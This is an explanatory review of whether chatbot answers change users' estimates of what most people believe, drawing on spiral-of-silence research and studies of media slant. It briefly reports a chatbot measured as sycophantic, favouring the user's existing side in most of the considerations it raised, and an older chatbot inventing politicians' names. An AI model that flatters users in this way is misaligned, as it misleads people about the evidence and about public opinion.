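# Do conversational AI systems shift users' perceptions of what most people believe?

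## What is a perceived majority, and how could a chatbot change it?

People have rough estimates of what others think. A voter, for example, has some idea how many of her fellow citizens want a new tax. Social scientists call such an estimate a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe or do. The perceived majority is the view that someone thinks most people hold, which can differ from the view most people actually hold. People act partly on these estimates, for instance when they decide whether an opinion is safe to voice.

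People estimate what most others believe from conversation, news, polls and social media, and chatbots may now be another source. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment on how AI advice affects choices, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of internal numbers. Developers adjust these numbers until the model predicts well how a text continues, then train it further to respond helpfully in conversation. To answer, the model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats this until the answer is complete. No step in this procedure counts opinions, although a chatbot with web search can find a poll and quote it.

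### Attitude, estimate and speech

Suppose Anna supports a congestion charge for drivers in her city. She thinks that about 30% of other people support it. When the subject comes up at work, she keeps quiet.

Her support for the charge is her own attitude, or first-order belief. Her 30% estimate is her second-order belief, and it means the perceived majority disagrees with her. Her silence at lunch reflects a low willingness to speak out, meaning her readiness to state her opinion to others. Each of these can change without the others. A friend could persuade Anna to stop supporting the charge without changing her 30% estimate. A newspaper poll could raise her estimate to 60% without changing her attitude. She could also move to a job with more talkative colleagues and start speaking up, while her attitude and estimate stay the same.

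Anna's 30% also has to be a share of some group, which might be her colleagues, the city's residents or the whole country. The group whose opinion someone has in mind is called the reference group, and it affects how accurate their estimate is. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022), a meta-analysis of 81 papers, found much smaller errors when people judged their own group than when they judged an out-group, as when Democrats judge Republicans. Living near people helps less, at least on climate policy. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that Americans were about as wrong about their own state as about the nation. When a chatbot says "many people feel that...", it names no reference group, so the user has to supply one.

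The opinion climate is the whole distribution of opinion that a person senses around her, along with the direction in which it seems to be changing. Anna may feel quite differently about a 30% share if she thinks it is growing than if she thinks it is shrinking. The spiral of silence theory starts from this sense of the climate. It holds that people who feel outnumbered fall silent, which makes their side look even smaller.

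### Two different errors about other people

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller (2023) recounts an early case from Daniel Katz's survey of college students, which Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most white fraternity members consistently voted to keep racial minorities out, though they privately claimed no personal objection to admitting them. Members who favoured admission were the majority but believed they were the minority.

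The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view. Miller distinguishes it statistically from pluralistic ignorance, which is a gap between a group's average guess about itself and its real position. False consensus is a positive correlation between people's own views and the views they attribute to others. In an invented city where 60% of residents support the congestion charge, either error could occur without the other.

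| Supporters' average guess | Opponents' average guess | Average guess of all residents | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | Pluralistic ignorance alone |
| 70% | 45% | 60% | False consensus alone |
| 45% | 30% | 39% | Both |

In the middle row, each side overestimates its own numbers, but the errors cancel, so the city's average guess is accurate. In the bottom row, everyone underestimates support, but supporters still guess higher than opponents do. The everyday definition of false consensus fits these supporters badly because they underestimate their own side, but researchers test for the correlation between people's own views and their guesses. Sparkman and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Democrats, Independents and Republicans all underestimated support for climate policies, and Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points below Democrats'.

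Only a group can be pluralistically ignorant, so Anna alone cannot be. Her low guess is also consistent with false consensus in her city, because opponents of the charge may be guessing even lower, at 20%.

The distinction matters because different chatbot behaviours would contribute to different errors. If a chatbot gave every user the same mistaken picture of public opinion, the average estimate would move away from the truth, and the result would be pluralistic ignorance. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted, would work differently. Conlon and Schwardmann measured it in a chatbot they had set up to resemble ordinary consumer products, and found that on average 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the side to which the participant already leaned. If users took such agreement as a hint about what other people think, supporters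 of a position would raise their estimates of public support for it and opponents would lower theirs, so the average could stay the same. An experiment that reported only the average change would then find no effect, even if the chatbot had pushed the two groups' estimates well apart.

Large groups are prone to pluralistic ignorance because nobody can observe everyone. People infer the general view from the members they see or hear, and Miller stresses that the most visible members are often unrepresentative. He cites a 1972 study of Vassar, then a liberal American college, where students thought their peers were more liberal than they were. Its author attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and faculty. In older studies, prison guards and inmates each overestimated their own side's hostility toward the other, which researchers attributed to hardliners who acted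 as spokesmen. A chatbot's answer would be one more item in the sample from which a person infers what most people believe.

People often misjudge what others believe, which leaves room for a chatbot to change their perceptions. Bursztyn and Yang counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely values spread and lets researchers compare effects across scales; by convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large.) Even so, only a fifth of the beliefs studied were guessed correctly by more than half of the respondents. The errors mostly fell on one side of the truth, which random carelessness would not produce. However, Bursztyn and Yang warn that published papers may over-represent topics on which people are wrong.

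### From a chatbot's answer to what colleagues hear

For a chatbot to change the opinion climate around Anna, four things have to happen in turn.

1. The chatbot's answer contains a cue about opinion. Anna asks about congestion charges, and the reply mentions that such schemes are "widely unpopular".
2. Anna revises her estimate of others, say from 30% to 20%.
3. The revised estimate changes what she says. She used to drop the occasional hint at lunch, and now she doesn't.
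4. Her changed speech alters what others see. Her colleagues hear one supporter fewer and adjust their own estimates.

AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* illustrates the end of this chain with a workplace example. Employees who doubt an initiative sense that they are outnumbered and nod along. Each takes the others' silence as agreement, so the initiative looks unanimously popular.

Each link needs its own evidence. Even if chatbots constantly mention what "most people" think, users might pay no attention. Users might also revise their estimates of what others think but keep talking as before, out of habit or because they care little about being outnumbered. The link between estimates and behaviour looks especially weak. Bursztyn and Yang found that experiments designed to correct people's estimates of others generally succeeded but only sometimes changed behaviour, and that large changes often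 appeared only in studies that measured behaviour straight after the correction.

In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether learning what others believe makes people more willing to voice their own opinion. They surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries and told some of them the actual share of their compatriots who accept that humans contribute to climate change. Among people who accept this themselves, the message had an estimated standardised effect of 0.05 on self-reported willingness to express that opinion. Under the statistical model, there is a 90% probability that the true effect lies between −0.02 and 0.11 (the 90% credible interval), a range that includes zero. If an explicit, accurate statement of majority support has this little effect, a passing remark in a chatbot's answer probably has less, at least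 on a topic like climate change.

Anna's new estimate may change her own attitude as well as what she says. She may reason that if so many residents dislike the charge, they have probably noticed a flaw in it. This is informational influence, in which a person changes her mind because she takes what others say as evidence about the matter. Or she may move toward the majority's view in order to be accepted. This is normative influence, which can change what people say, what they think, or both.

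A change in a person's own attitude can also change their estimate of what others believe. Suppose a chatbot gives Anna good arguments against the charge, never mentions public opinion, and persuades her. Because people tend to assume that others agree with them, her estimate of public support for the charge may fall too. An experimenter who measured only that estimate might wrongly attribute the change to a cue about public opinion. To distinguish the two causes, researchers need to measure attitudes and estimates separately, and preferably vary the cue while holding the arguments fixed.

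### How researchers measure the links

Researchers measure cues in a chatbot's answers by coding the text. Conlon and Schwardmann studied arguments rather than opinion cues. They listed 201 considerations that might come up and had a second AI model mark which of them appeared in each of about 10,000 conversations. They then checked its ratings of a subset against those of human assistants. The same method would work for phrases such as "most people".

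Researchers usually measure second-order beliefs by asking for a percentage, such as the share of adults in the respondent's country who support a policy. The question is simple and the answer can be compared with a true value, but the measure is crude. The answers that Sparkman and colleagues collected clustered around 50% and 25%, which suggests that many respondents chose a convenient number. Someone who answers 50% may believe that the public is evenly split, or may have no idea.

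Carlson and Hill (2021), in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, designed a method to separate uncertainty from error. They asked participants how likely it was that individual respondents to a large American election survey had voted for Donald Trump rather than Hillary Clinton in 2016. They then revealed facts about each respondent, such as race or party, and asked again after each fact. Participants could express doubt by giving a probability near one half, and the repeated questions showed how they updated their guesses. Participants were fairly accurate, overestimating Trump's support by 2.3 points on average, but their guesses favored their own candidate by 3.5 points among Clinton voters and 8.6 points among Trump voters.

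Carlson and Hill also paid respondents for accurate answers. Without payment, a respondent may not bother to think, or may answer to show support for her side. Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* discusses this second problem, in which people insincerely report politically congenial views because doing so is gratifying. An ardent supporter of the congestion charge, for example, might put its support at 80% without believing it. In chatbot experiments, a participant who has just read that most people favour a policy can also easily guess what the researchers hope to see, and may give a high number to please them. Payment gives her a reason to report her real estimate. If she still repeats the chatbot's figure when a wrong answer would lose her money, she has probably come to believe it.

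Carlson and Hill randomly chose which participants to pay, and their summary, *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others?*, reports that payment improved accuracy, but not dramatically. Across the literature, Bursztyn and Yang found no systematic relation between payment and the share of people who were wrong, though this is a weaker test because paid and unpaid studies also differ in other ways. Unpaid estimates are therefore usable. But any effect of a short chat on these estimates is likely to be small, and a modest distortion from carelessness or politeness could hide or imitate it.

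Conlon and Schwardmann included paid estimates of other people's choices in a chatbot experiment. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They chatted with an AI model for up to four minutes before some decisions but not others. After each choice, they stated how confident they were and guessed what fraction of participants had chosen above a set threshold, such as giving away more than $1.50. The researchers drew one of each participant's ten guesses and paid $0.25 if it was within five percentage points of the truth. A correct guess was therefore worth only about two and a half cents on average, which is a mild incentive. Still, the design separates participants' own choices from their estimates of others, and it includes a comparison without any chat. The researchers could also check the guesses against exact figures, because the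 guesses were about other participants. Guesses about opinion in a whole country can only be checked against polls, in which people may misreport their own views on sensitive subjects.

Researchers cannot pay participants for accuracy when measuring willingness to speak out, because there is no correct answer to reward. Most simply ask people whether they would speak out, as Geiger and colleagues did. Self-report is cheap and works in many countries at once, but speaking up in a real conversation may carry risks that answering a question about an imagined one does not. Researchers can instead give participants a real discussion thread and record whether they post, which side they take and how bluntly they write. This behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, but it is also harder to interpret, because a participant who posts nothing may be afraid of the majority or may just be bored.

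To test whether a change in what people say affects how others perceive majority opinion, researchers need a second group of participants. They can show this group the threads that the first group wrote, including who stayed silent, and ask what share of the first group supports the policy. If people who read threads by chatbot users give different answers from people who read threads by non-users, the chatbot has affected the perceptions of people beyond those who talked to it.

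## Do people stay silent when they think they are outnumbered?

The idea that people who feel outnumbered fall silent, and that their silence then misleads everyone else, comes from Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German communication scholar who also directed the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation. It grew out of a puzzle before the 1965 West German federal election. As AURA Lab recounts, the two main parties stayed level in voting intentions, but voters' second-order beliefs, in this case their expectations about who would win, swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann concluded that voters were sensing a change in the opinion climate.

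### From fear of isolation to a spiral

Noelle-Neumann, in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), assumes that for most people, avoiding isolation matters more than their own judgement. She relied partly on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after the rest of the group had agreed on a wrong answer. By her account, about a fifth of the participants never wavered, and her theory is about the other four-fifths. Her "fear of isolation" also includes doubt about one's own capacity for judgement, so it mixes normative influence (wanting acceptance) with informational influence (thinking the others may be right).

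To avoid isolation, people have to know which opinions are risky to express. Noelle-Neumann proposed that everyone has a "quasi-statistical organ", a habit of watching the people around them and estimating how many are for and against something, how strongly each side feels and, above all, how likely each side is to win. She thought people depend almost entirely on the mass media for both the facts and their sense of what others think about anything outside their personal surroundings. In 1974 she left open how a view comes to dominate the media.

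The spiral comes from how people act on these estimates. People who sense that their side is gaining speak freely, while those who sense that it is losing become less sure of themselves and say less. Everyone then hears the first view more often, and from more confident people, and revises their estimates, which silences more of the losing side. Noelle-Neumann borrowed an example from Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution. After the French Church fell silent in the eighteenth century, people who still believed feared being the only ones left, so they joined in the general contempt for religion. Eventually one view becomes what she called public opinion, "the opinion which can be voiced in public without fear of sanctions".

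She also predicted that when the expected trend conflicts with the current numbers, the trend matters more. Anna would be fairly willing to defend the congestion charge if she believed her 30% was growing. Someone who thinks 55% agree with them but expects that share to collapse would be more cautious.

### What the early surveys found

Noelle-Neumann tested these ideas in surveys of 1,000 to 2,000 West Germans each, mostly in 1971 and 1972, on twelve topics ranging from abortion law to corporal punishment. Interviewers asked respondents for their own opinion, what they thought most people in the country believed, and how they expected opinion to change. To measure willingness to speak out, she devised what researchers now call the train test. Respondents imagined a long train journey on which other passengers began discussing a controversial subject, and said whether they would join in.

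Most people were unwilling to join the conversation, whatever their views. Across four of the topics, 51% were unwilling to talk, 36% were willing, and the rest were undecided. Among men, 45% were willing, compared with 29% of women. Among executives and senior civil servants, 47% were willing, compared with 19% of farmers.

Her main comparison was among people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Of those who welcomed the prospect, 53% would discuss it on the train, compared with only 28% of those who saw it as a danger, although the second group was larger. People who welcomed socialism might simply have been more interested in politics, so she split the sample by political interest. The gap remained, at 24 points among people interested in politics and 18 points among the rest. But people on the left may still have been more talkative for reasons unrelated to who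 was winning.

A 1971 survey on recognising East Germany as a second state shows why she cared about trends. Supporters and opponents were about equally numerous, and each side tended to think it had the majority (49% of supporters and 57% of opponents), which is the false consensus effect again. They differed far more in their expectations, with 70% of supporters expecting their side to grow over the next twelve months, compared with 29% of opponents.

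During the 1972 election campaign, she observed that voting intentions shifted toward the side that presented itself more forcefully in public, and that expectations of that side's victory rose before intentions to vote for it did. This finding concerns people's own attitudes, however, and because ballots are secret, fear of disapproval cannot directly explain a change in how someone votes. Her explanation therefore depends on the other half of the motive she proposes, that people who keep hearing one side begin to doubt their own.

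Results on two of the twelve topics did not fit Noelle-Neumann's theory. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw were a small minority, as were people who wanted more influence for the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, yet both groups were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann called such people a hard core. She reasoned that after a long struggle, the only people left on the losing side are those who refuse to conform, and that they either get used to isolation or seek out people and media that agree with them. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can call any talkative minority a hard core after the fact. *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism* (Thurre, Gale and Staerklé, 2019) included a hard-core measure in a study of 15 European countries. The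 researchers were surprised to find that such people were not consistently more outspoken than others.

Noelle-Neumann also acknowledged that further studies were needed to confirm her third hypothesis, that people overestimate whichever opinion is more visible in public. Her theory needs this step to explain how some people's silence leads others to stay silent too.

### How strong is the link?

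Researchers have pooled the evidence at least three times. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan combined 17 studies in 1997, and the same team published another meta-analysis in 2007. According to Thurre and colleagues, both found a small but statistically significant link between feeling supported and being willing to speak. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018), the largest of the three, covers 66 studies and more than 27,000 participants and reports a correlation of 0.10.

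A correlation of 0.10 means that perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. Suppose that half of a population feels supported and half feels outnumbered, and that half of all people speak up. A correlation of 0.10 means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, against 45% of those who feel outnumbered, a small gap of about 0.2 SD. If a chatbot convinced a hundred people who felt supported that they were outnumbered, about ten of them would stop speaking up, and even that assumes the correlation is entirely causal. Noelle-Neumann's socialism comparison corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, so her best-known result was considerably stronger than the average later result.

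The correlation was much larger than the average in one case, reaching 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affect their daily lives. In the same imaginary population, that correlation would mean that 67% of those who felt supported would speak, compared with 33% of those who felt outnumbered.

Evidence from social media also suggests that people pay attention to those they know. For a 2014 report, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,801 American adults about Edward Snowden's revelations of government surveillance. People who thought their Facebook network agreed with them were about twice as likely to join a discussion of the subject there, according to Policy Options (2014).

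This is consistent with people worrying more about speaking to strangers. The Free Speech Center's *Self-Censorship and the Spiral of Silence* describes a 2022 survey of about 1,500 Americans in which 45% were worried about expressing their views to immediate family and 62% about doing so publicly in their community. The two findings measure different things. Someone may be nervous in front of any crowd, whatever she thinks it believes, but decide whether to speak at dinner based on who is there, because she knows her family's opinions fairly well and will have to live with their reaction.

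A chatbot can give Anna information about national opinion, but it usually has none about her sister or her colleagues. It could mainly change her impression of what strangers think, so the small average correlation is probably a better guide to its effect on her speech than the large one.

### Unspoken opinions on Reddit

People who stay silent leave no posts to collect, so researchers who study silence online have to ask people what they are holding back. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) did this on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. The study needed topics that members would regard as legitimate but disagree about. The researchers used a language model to generate 40, each with two opposing viewpoints. They discarded unclear ones, had active members check the rest for relevance, and drew 11 at random from the remaining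 30.

They also checked whether the generated topics seemed authentic. Members saw one generated topic alongside four real ones from their subreddit and tried to pick the one that didn't belong. They picked the generated topic 18.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

The survey participants were Americans who belonged to political subreddits and had passed a quiz about them. For each topic, they chose the viewpoint they agreed with and rated how much most members of the subreddit would agree with it. They then imagined a relevant thread where nobody had made the point yet, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it under their main account. The researchers excluded any viewpoint that a participant thought the subreddit should not allow, so the results cover only opinions that people consider acceptable but might still not voice. The final sample was 439 responses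 from 58 people in twelve subreddits.

Participants were unlikely to post or undecided in 72.1% of cases when they felt they were in the minority, and in about half of cases when they felt they were in the majority. They rated their likelihood of posting at 3.01 on average for minority views and 4.15 for majority views. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted for how often people post, how strongly they agree and several other factors, a gap of 0.76 points remained. The gap varied a great deal by topic. Participants were about four times as likely to share a majority view as a minority view on affirmative action, but slightly more willing to share the minority view on drone warfare.

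The 72% figure and the correlation of 0.10 are closer than they look, because about half of the majority views would also have gone unposted, and silence here includes answers of "neither likely nor unlikely". Participants also counted as a minority if they thought most members were neutral. Adding perceived minority status and three features of the community to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from about 22% to 24%. Adding stable differences between individuals and between subreddits raised it to 81%. Whether people generally post matters far more than whether they feel outnumbered on a particular topic. With only 58 participants, the figures could shift considerably in a repeat of the study.

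Participants were also more willing to share minority views in subreddits they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more posts. Zhao and colleagues had expected moderation to encourage people to speak by protecting them from abuse. They suggest that users who see posts disappear may fear that theirs will be removed too, or suspect the moderators of bias.

The study is also relevant to the step that Noelle-Neumann left untested. In r/politics, a very large subreddit for American political news, 74.4% of shared links had a liberal slant, while only 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. Anyone who judged the members by the links would overestimate how many were liberal. Self-silencing could produce this gap, but so could liberals enjoying posting more. The researchers also inferred the slant from the news outlets, not from anything the members wrote.

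### Putting a name to an opinion

Saying that you would post is easier than posting, and *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) tested a decision closer to real posting in two online experiments with 3,152 Americans in 2021 and 2023. Participants rated their agreement with statements on two divisive subjects, whether trans women should be allowed in women's sports competitions and whether many people are too sensitive about race. The researchers then asked for permission to publish each answer on a public Twitter page, first anonymously and then under the participant's name. They told participants that they would request the names from Prolific, the platform used to recruit them.

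Participants' names were unlikely to be published because Prolific had rejected such requests before, and the researchers told participants this at the end. But only 13% of those asked had thought publication extremely unlikely. Participants who refused could reconsider in return for extra tickets in a $100 lottery.

Only 24% of participants agreed to publish their answers under their name without extra payment. Conservative answers were more common in the sample, but people who gave strongly progressive answers were the most willing to publish, and about 40% of them agreed. With other characteristics held constant, people who gave the most conservative answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to agree than those who gave the most progressive one. Among Republicans, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

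Some participants first read what percentage of an earlier group had agreed to publish. They were randomly assigned to see either a high figure (60% or 67%, depending on the statement) or a low one (13% or 7%). The high figure raised willingness to publish by about 5 percentage points compared with the low one, a modest effect given the very large difference between the figures. In a follow-up that added a group shown no figure, the high figure raised willingness by 4.5 points relative to that group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

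This experiment varied how many others speak, without revealing which side they were on. It therefore tests whether people speak more openly when others do, and only indirectly whether they fall silent when they feel outnumbered. Morales and Samahita also asked participants to guess others' opinions, rewarding correct answers with extra lottery tickets. The high figure did not significantly change their estimates of what participants in general believed, but it led them to place the people who publish further to the right.

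Those guesses are a problem for the spiral of silence, because participants thought that people willing to publish were more left-wing than participants overall. They knew that the published opinions were skewed and allowed for it. If people generally make this allowance, one person's silence will mislead others less than Noelle-Neumann supposed.

### Objections to the theory

Critics have long complained that people risk nothing socially when they answer a question about an imaginary train journey. The question also measures a private intention, whereas other people can react only to what someone actually does. Thurre and colleagues point out that Noelle-Neumann's later book treats wearing a campaign button as a way of talking, and leaving it off despite firm convictions as "a way of keeping quiet". They therefore used the European Social Survey, which asks whether people have signed a petition,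 displayed a badge or sticker, or joined a demonstration in the past year. Their data covered 195,194 people in 15 countries from 2002 to 2016, when right-wing populist parties were gaining ground.

People who favoured immigration were more outspoken than opponents in all 15 countries. Over time, they became less outspoken relative to opponents in France, Ireland and Switzerland, and more so in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom. Thurre and colleagues interpret these trends as spirals running in opposite directions, each shaped by national politics, but the survey gives this interpretation limited support. In Germany, supporters of immigration grew more outspoken while supporters of the European Union grew less so, yet the survey did not ask what any petition or demonstration was about, so the same acts counted as evidence on both issues. It also did not ask people what they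 thought the majority believed, so it tests the theory against real behaviour without measuring the second-order belief that is supposed to drive that behaviour.

The publishing experiment better addresses the complaint about hypothetical questions, and it also found a modest effect. Matthes and colleagues found no sign that the correlation depended on how studies measured their variables.

Another dispute concerns whose opinion counts. Noelle-Neumann asked respondents about "most people in the Federal Republic", but critics argue that people may care much more about what their friends think. The correlation of 0.34 among family, friends and neighbours supports the critics. However, Noelle-Neumann's theory never excluded people nearby. One of her first examples is neighbours who press each other to clear snow from the pavement, while the strangers in her train example stand for the wider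 public. Thurre and colleagues note that the average correlation of 0.10 holds for both national opinion and reference groups. The choice of group still matters in practice, because the same person can be in the majority in one group and the minority in another. For example, opponents of abortion felt outnumbered in r/politics but not in r/conservative.

Speaking out may also increase perceived support, because talkative people may hear more agreement when those who disagree with them keep quiet. Confident people may also both talk more and be especially prone to false consensus. Either explanation would produce a correlation between perceived support and speaking out, even if neither estimates nor fear affected what people say.

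Matthes (2015), in *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, addressed part of this problem by surveying the same people three times about unemployment and estimating how each person's perceptions and willingness to speak changed together. He found the pattern the theory predicts, and stable traits such as confidence cannot explain a change within one person. His method does not show which change came first. Randomised experiments can settle that, but they provide little support for the theory. In the climate experiment by Geiger and colleagues, the effect on willingness to speak was close to zero. However, climate change may be a poor test because many people feel little risk in agreeing with the science.

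The theory may also not hold across cultures, since Noelle-Neumann based it on West German surveys but offered it as a general account of public opinion. According to McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory*, she replied that researchers should adapt the test to local habits, for instance by replacing the train with a bus trip. This makes the question intelligible where few people take long train journeys, but it does not address the possibility that the consequences of disagreeing differ between societies. The European results do not resolve this either, because countries with opposite trends also differed in their parties, their media and the state of the immigration debate.

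Noelle-Neumann assumed from the outset that people stay silent because they fear isolation, and this is the least tested part of the theory. A study can find that outnumbered people speak less without showing that they are afraid, since they may be bored, polite or unsure of the facts. In an online experiment for a 2025 doctoral dissertation, Juncosa tested the link directly and found no significant relationship between fear of isolation and willingness to express an opinion. Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan, whose work Heterodox Academy describes, developed a scale in 2005 for a related trait, the general tendency to withhold opinions from people who may disagree. Zhao and colleagues included the scale in their survey, and it did not significantly predict who would post, though 58 people is a small sample for finding differences in personality.

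Morales and Samahita tried to heighten fear by having some participants read about people who had lost their jobs after a social media backlash. This lowered willingness to publish by only about two points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that such stories may already have been too familiar to add to people's fear. But among independent voters, the text made those with more conservative views less willing to publish than those with progressive views. Fear seems to keep some people quiet, but many others seem to have nothing they want to say. People on the right more often gave fear of backlash as their reason for refusing, while moderates more often said they didn't care about the issue.

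A defender could answer that people sense the climate of opinion unconsciously, as Noelle-Neumann came to argue, and so cannot report their fear of isolation in a questionnaire. This may be true, but it would also mean that the theory can't be tested in the most obvious way, by asking people.

If fear of isolation is the motive, anonymity should weaken the effect. But across the 66 studies, the correlation was no smaller online than offline. One explanation is that people online are often far from anonymous. A Facebook profile carries a real name, and even a Reddit pseudonym can gain a reputation and a searchable history. Some of Zhao's participants said they would rather post a minority view from a throwaway account, created for one occasion and then abandoned.

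Upvotes allow a cleaner comparison because other users cannot see who cast them. Among views they agreed with, Zhao's participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of those held by the majority and 65.4% of those held by a minority. This gap is narrower than the one for posting, as the theory predicts, and after statistical adjustment it was no longer clearly different from zero (p = 0.07). Participants would upvote about half of the minority views they were unwilling to post. If the remaining gap is real, fear of other people is unlikely to explain it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that users also base upvotes on what they think the community would want to see, and may consider a view that few members share less worth promoting, even when they hold it themselves.

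## Why might a chatbot's answer be taken as a sign of what most people think?

Noelle-Neumann thought that people learn about the climate of opinion from those around them and, for anything further away, from the mass media. A chatbot is neither. It doesn't live in Anna's city, so its view of the congestion charge isn't part of public opinion there. If its answer changes her estimate of public support, she must be treating the answer as evidence of what other people think.

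A user might take a chatbot's answer as a sign of what most people think for several reasons. The answer may state outright what most people think. It may favor one side, and the user may expect that slant to influence others. She may believe that the model blends together everything people write online. If the chatbot agrees with her, she may feel that other people do too, and if it refuses to answer, she may infer that a view is taboo. Researchers have studied these explanations very unevenly, and much of the best evidence concerns newspapers.

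### Explicit claims about the majority

Most simply, a chatbot can tell the user what most people think, for example that "most residents oppose congestion charges", and the user may believe it. People do pick up such information from the news. McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017), in *Thinking about the media*, a review of research on how people perceive the media and its effects, report that people who read a story featuring a poll give estimates of public opinion close to the poll's figures. A vaguer claim may have less effect. In one experiment they describe, a news story that stated which position the majority held had no overall effect on readers' estimates.

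There is some anecdotal evidence for chatbots. Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, had participants in India and Ireland use either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to find out which elected politicians were openly LGBTQ. ChatGPT was usually wrong and sometimes invented names. In follow-up interviews with 23 participants, one described the "visibility" of LGBTQ people in Indian politics as a surprising revelation and had told friends about it. Another had read that India's parliament had four openly LGBTQ members, when it had none. The answer "felt normal" to this participant, who already thought acceptance was rising. Here a belief about society made a false answer credible, which is the reverse of an answer shaping a belief about society.

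These interviews suggest that some users treat a chatbot's factual claims as new information about their society. But a group's visibility doesn't show how many people accept it, and the researchers did not ask participants to estimate public opinion before and after the task. The chatbot they used, ChatGPT 3.5, is also long out of date.

### Inferring opinion from slant

A chatbot's answer can affect what users think most people believe, even if it doesn't mention public opinion. McLeod and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Mutz and Soss of a newspaper that campaigned on a local issue. The campaign did not change readers' own opinions, but readers thought it had changed opinion in their community.

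In 1998, the communication researcher Albert Gunther proposed an explanation he called the persuasive press inference. Suppose Anna reads a newspaper article that is hostile to the congestion charge. She assumes that other coverage is similar, that many other residents have seen it, and that it has turned some of them against the charge. She therefore lowers her estimate of public support, even if the article has not persuaded her. She can easily assume that the coverage swayed other residents because people tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves.

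Several experiments support Gunther. People who read an article slanted toward one side generally estimated that the public leaned that way too. In the most informative test, McLeod and colleagues also varied how many people the article appeared to reach. They reported that the slant affected estimates only when participants thought the article had a wide audience. If readers had simply treated the article as a sample of public opinion, the size of its audience should not have mattered. In *Effects of News Slant and Base Rate Information on Perceived Public Opinion* (1999), Gunther and Christen found that slant affected estimates even when the story contained figures that pointed the other way.

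However, a slanted article may also persuade its readers, who would then shift their estimates of public opinion in the same direction because people tend to assume that others share their views (false consensus). In Gunther's own 1998 experiment, readers' attitudes moved along with their estimates. In 2010, Huge and Glynn found that perceived media bias did not help explain people's estimates once they had accounted for false consensus.

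The inference also seems to depend on how much people care about the issue. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002), in *Hostile Media Perceptions*, studied the 1997 strike at the delivery company UPS. They gave a deliberately balanced news article to 84 UPS managers, 51 members of the striking union and 54 students who favoured neither side. Managers and union members each saw the article as biased against them. Under the persuasive press inference, each side would have thought the public was turning against it, but their estimates of public opinion followed their own views of the strike. Only the neutral students based their estimates partly on the slant they perceived. An answer that leans against the congestion charge might therefore affect Anna's estimate of public opinion less than that of someone who has barely thought about the charge.

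These experiments used news stories, and Gunther's assumptions fit chatbots less well. Newspaper readers know that other people get the same page, but a chatbot conversation is private. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults said they use chatbots, but Anna can't know how many of them asked about congestion charges or what answers they got. If she thinks chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, she should expect supporters and opponents to have received different answers, so she has no common slant from which to infer what most people think.

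She would also have to believe that chatbots sway other people. In a study of moral advice from ChatGPT, which the technology news site The Decoder covered, 80% of participants thought the advice would not influence them, and 67% thought it would not influence others. Participants were therefore more likely to rule out influence on themselves than on others, as Gunther's theory requires. But the two-thirds who ruled out influence on others would have little reason to infer public opinion from a chatbot's slant.

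### An average of the internet

Anna would not need these assumptions if she thought that a chatbot reflects public opinion instead of shaping it. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so she might treat its answer as a summary of what people think and give it a great deal of weight. That mistake would be understandable, but people who write a lot online are not a random sample of the public, and developers adjust the model's answers after it has learned from the text.

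Few people seem to describe chatbots this way. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the data. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it predicts which words should come next. Regular users did no better. On a separate question, 39% knew that AI learns to write from huge amounts of text.

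Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will probably take "congestion charges reduce traffic" as a fact about traffic, not about public opinion. But the same person may readily believe an explicit claim about what most people think, because they assume the chatbot has looked up a poll. This misconception therefore makes the explicit route more plausible and the averaging route less so.

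Interview findings are similar. Interviewees in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) had three ideas of how ChatGPT produces answers. Four saw the process more or less as magic, and eight saw ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that finds and perhaps combines existing answers. Six, all with technical backgrounds, saw it as a system that imitates patterns in text. Combining search results is fairly close to averaging them, but the results could be expert articles as easily as ordinary people's opinions.

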